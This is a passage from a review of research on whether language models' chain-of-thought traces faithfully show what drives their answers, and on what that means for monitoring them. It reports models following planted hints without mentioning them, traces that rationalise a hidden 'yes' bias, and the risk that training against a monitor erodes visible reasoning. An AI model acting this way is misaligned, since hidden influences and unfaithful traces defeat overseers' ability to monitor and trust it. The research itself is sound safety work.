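Even when a trace mentions everything relevant, a reader may misjudge which parts affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by rerunning the model from each point in a trace. The value of a partial trace is the probability that the model, continuing from there, reaches the answer it originally gave. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

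advantage = value after the step − value before the step.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote at two steps that it might have made an error. The first step left the value unchanged, but the second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised the value from about 0.52 to about 0.94, an advantage of 0.42.

Du and colleagues estimated each value from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if it changed the value by more than 0.1 with high confidence. Only about 2% of the steps from their main model, Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, met this standard. They then asked judges to rate every step from the text alone and scored the resulting rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.02, but even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.5 to 0.6 because the labels are estimates.

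The best untrained judge scored between a sixth and a ninth of that ceiling. Training on labelled steps raised scores to about 0.3 for traces that ended in a wrong answer, but to no more than 0.10 for familiar problems that the model got right. Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to success. They also point out that a wrong answer often first appears in the step that states it, which gives a judge an easy clue.

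By the same measure, Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode wrote at least one consequential step, meaning one that the outcome depended on, in 58% of its responses to 100 moral dilemmas. When a cue suggested an answer, that share fell to 15%. The model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it.

### Unused steps and redundant steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, used a test that needs fewer resources. They deleted one step at a time from a finished trace, gave the rest back to the model and checked whether the answer changed. The necessity rate is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They also showed the model each step alone to see whether it was enough to produce the answer, and shuffled the steps.

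| Model | Necessity, film-review sentiment | Necessity, GSM8K | Necessity, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% | not reported |

Six small models averaged 55% on GSM8K. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, and the owner uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. When Basu and Chakraborty removed the subtraction step, Qwen3-0.6B answered $32 instead of $18, but Claude Opus 4.6 still answered $18 when they removed either of its two steps. They conclude that most of the large models' reasoning is "decorative".

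If the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the model can manage without that step now, but it may still have used the step when it first wrote the trace. If someone deletes step 3 from the ticket trace, the last line still reads "108 + 6 = 114", and a model can copy the total from there. If they delete the last line instead, the model has only one addition left to do. In both cases the model still has the question and can redo the missing work.

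Redundancy causes the same problem. Suppose a trace works out the discounted total twice, once from 144 and once from the $9 ticket. Deleting either calculation leaves the other, so every step has a necessity of zero even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this and argue that the sufficiency test resolves it, since a model that recovers the answer from any single step isn't combining information from several. But a capable model might recover the answer from the question alone, which would make every step look sufficient.

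Du and colleagues discuss a related limit of the advantage measure. A capable model that has written 144 will multiply by 0.75 in nearly every continuation. The value is close to 1 both before and after step 3, so the step has almost no advantage, even though the conclusion depends on it. For the same reason, a high value at the start of a trace does not mean that the model already has the answer. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but they measure the value by letting the model reason to the end, so a model that reliably works out the answer while writing the trace would get the same value.

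Changing a step can be more informative than deleting it. If 108 becomes 118 throughout the ticket trace and the model then answers 124, it is using the written number. If it still answers 114, it has either ignored the number or corrected it. Hao and colleagues' planted instructions changed most of the lists, so written reasoning can strongly affect even large models' output, but the effect varies by task. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) altered models' internal states and found that the trace had almost no influence on the answers to many factual questions but a moderate influence on some logic problems.

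### What the other tests require

Tests that compare a model's behaviour across runs can reveal influences nobody planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to one such question in all 25 attempts and to its reverse in 23 of 25, giving different release dates to support each answer. Each trace was a coherent argument, and only the comparison exposed the preference for "yes". Across 7,400 pairs, between 3% and about 20% showed a consistent bias, depending on the model. The wording may have affected which facts the models recalled. If so, the traces could still describe how the models reached their answers.

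This method takes little effort, but someone has to guess which influence to vary. An evaluator who never suspects that a model prefers "yes" won't reverse the question, so evaluators still need a list, in this case of possible causes.

Resampling from inside a trace requires no such guess, but it takes a lot of computation. At 50 continuations per step, a 300-step trace requires 15,000 continuations, and reasoning models can write more than 1,000 steps. The evaluator must also be able to restart the model from a partial trace, and outsiders can't do this if the developer shows only summaries. Basu and Chakraborty's removal test needs about 15 runs for a six-step trace and costs $1 to $2 per model and task, but its result is more ambiguous.

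Probes take little compute to run once trained, and they can detect information that does not appear in the text. But they need access to the model's activations and labelled examples of the influence, and they may fail on new material. A simple probe for whether a user's opinion had swayed the model scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but fell to chance on judging sarcasm. Some of that drop came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

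### When traces remain informative

A model can follow most of the hints in these experiments, such as a professor's suggested answer, without writing anything about them. But if a harmful task requires long reasoning, the model may have to write down much of what it is doing. In a 2025 study that supported this argument, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that Gemini models followed simple hints without mentioning them, but wrote out their reasoning when they followed hints that required calculation.

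Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the study on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 difficult science questions that it could usually get right without a hint. Simple hints stated the wrong answer, while complex hints encoded it, for instance as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hinted answer is C.

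With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. GPT-5.5 may have mentioned the hint in some of these cases, since OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of that model's reasoning.

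The complex hints mostly failed to change the answers, so the result is better evidence that such hints have little effect than that traces disclose them. *Necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention*, a small student project, reached the same conclusion with three model families. Dhoot notes that the experiment can't show whether the models were unable to follow a complex hint without mentioning it or just less inclined to follow it.

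In a further experiment, Dhoot measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode several kinds of hint by comparing its accuracy with and without written reasoning. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing, for example, but most of the others could not. If models wrote out their reasoning only when they had to, silent following should have been common for hints they could decode internally. But it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint, and it had little relation to how much the model needed written reasoning. Models often showed their working when they could have left it out. That is encouraging for monitoring today, but Dhoot points out that a habit models don't need could disappear if developers trained them against a monitor.

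Other evidence suggests that the content of a long trace matters. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut traces off at successive points and had models answer from each partial trace. Accuracy rose as the models received more of the trace, mainly because of its relevant content rather than its length or style. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an early study of such tests, models reasoned less faithfully on easier versions of addition problems. This result fits the argument from necessity, but it also means the protection can weaken as models improve, because a problem that now requires pages of reasoning may later require none.
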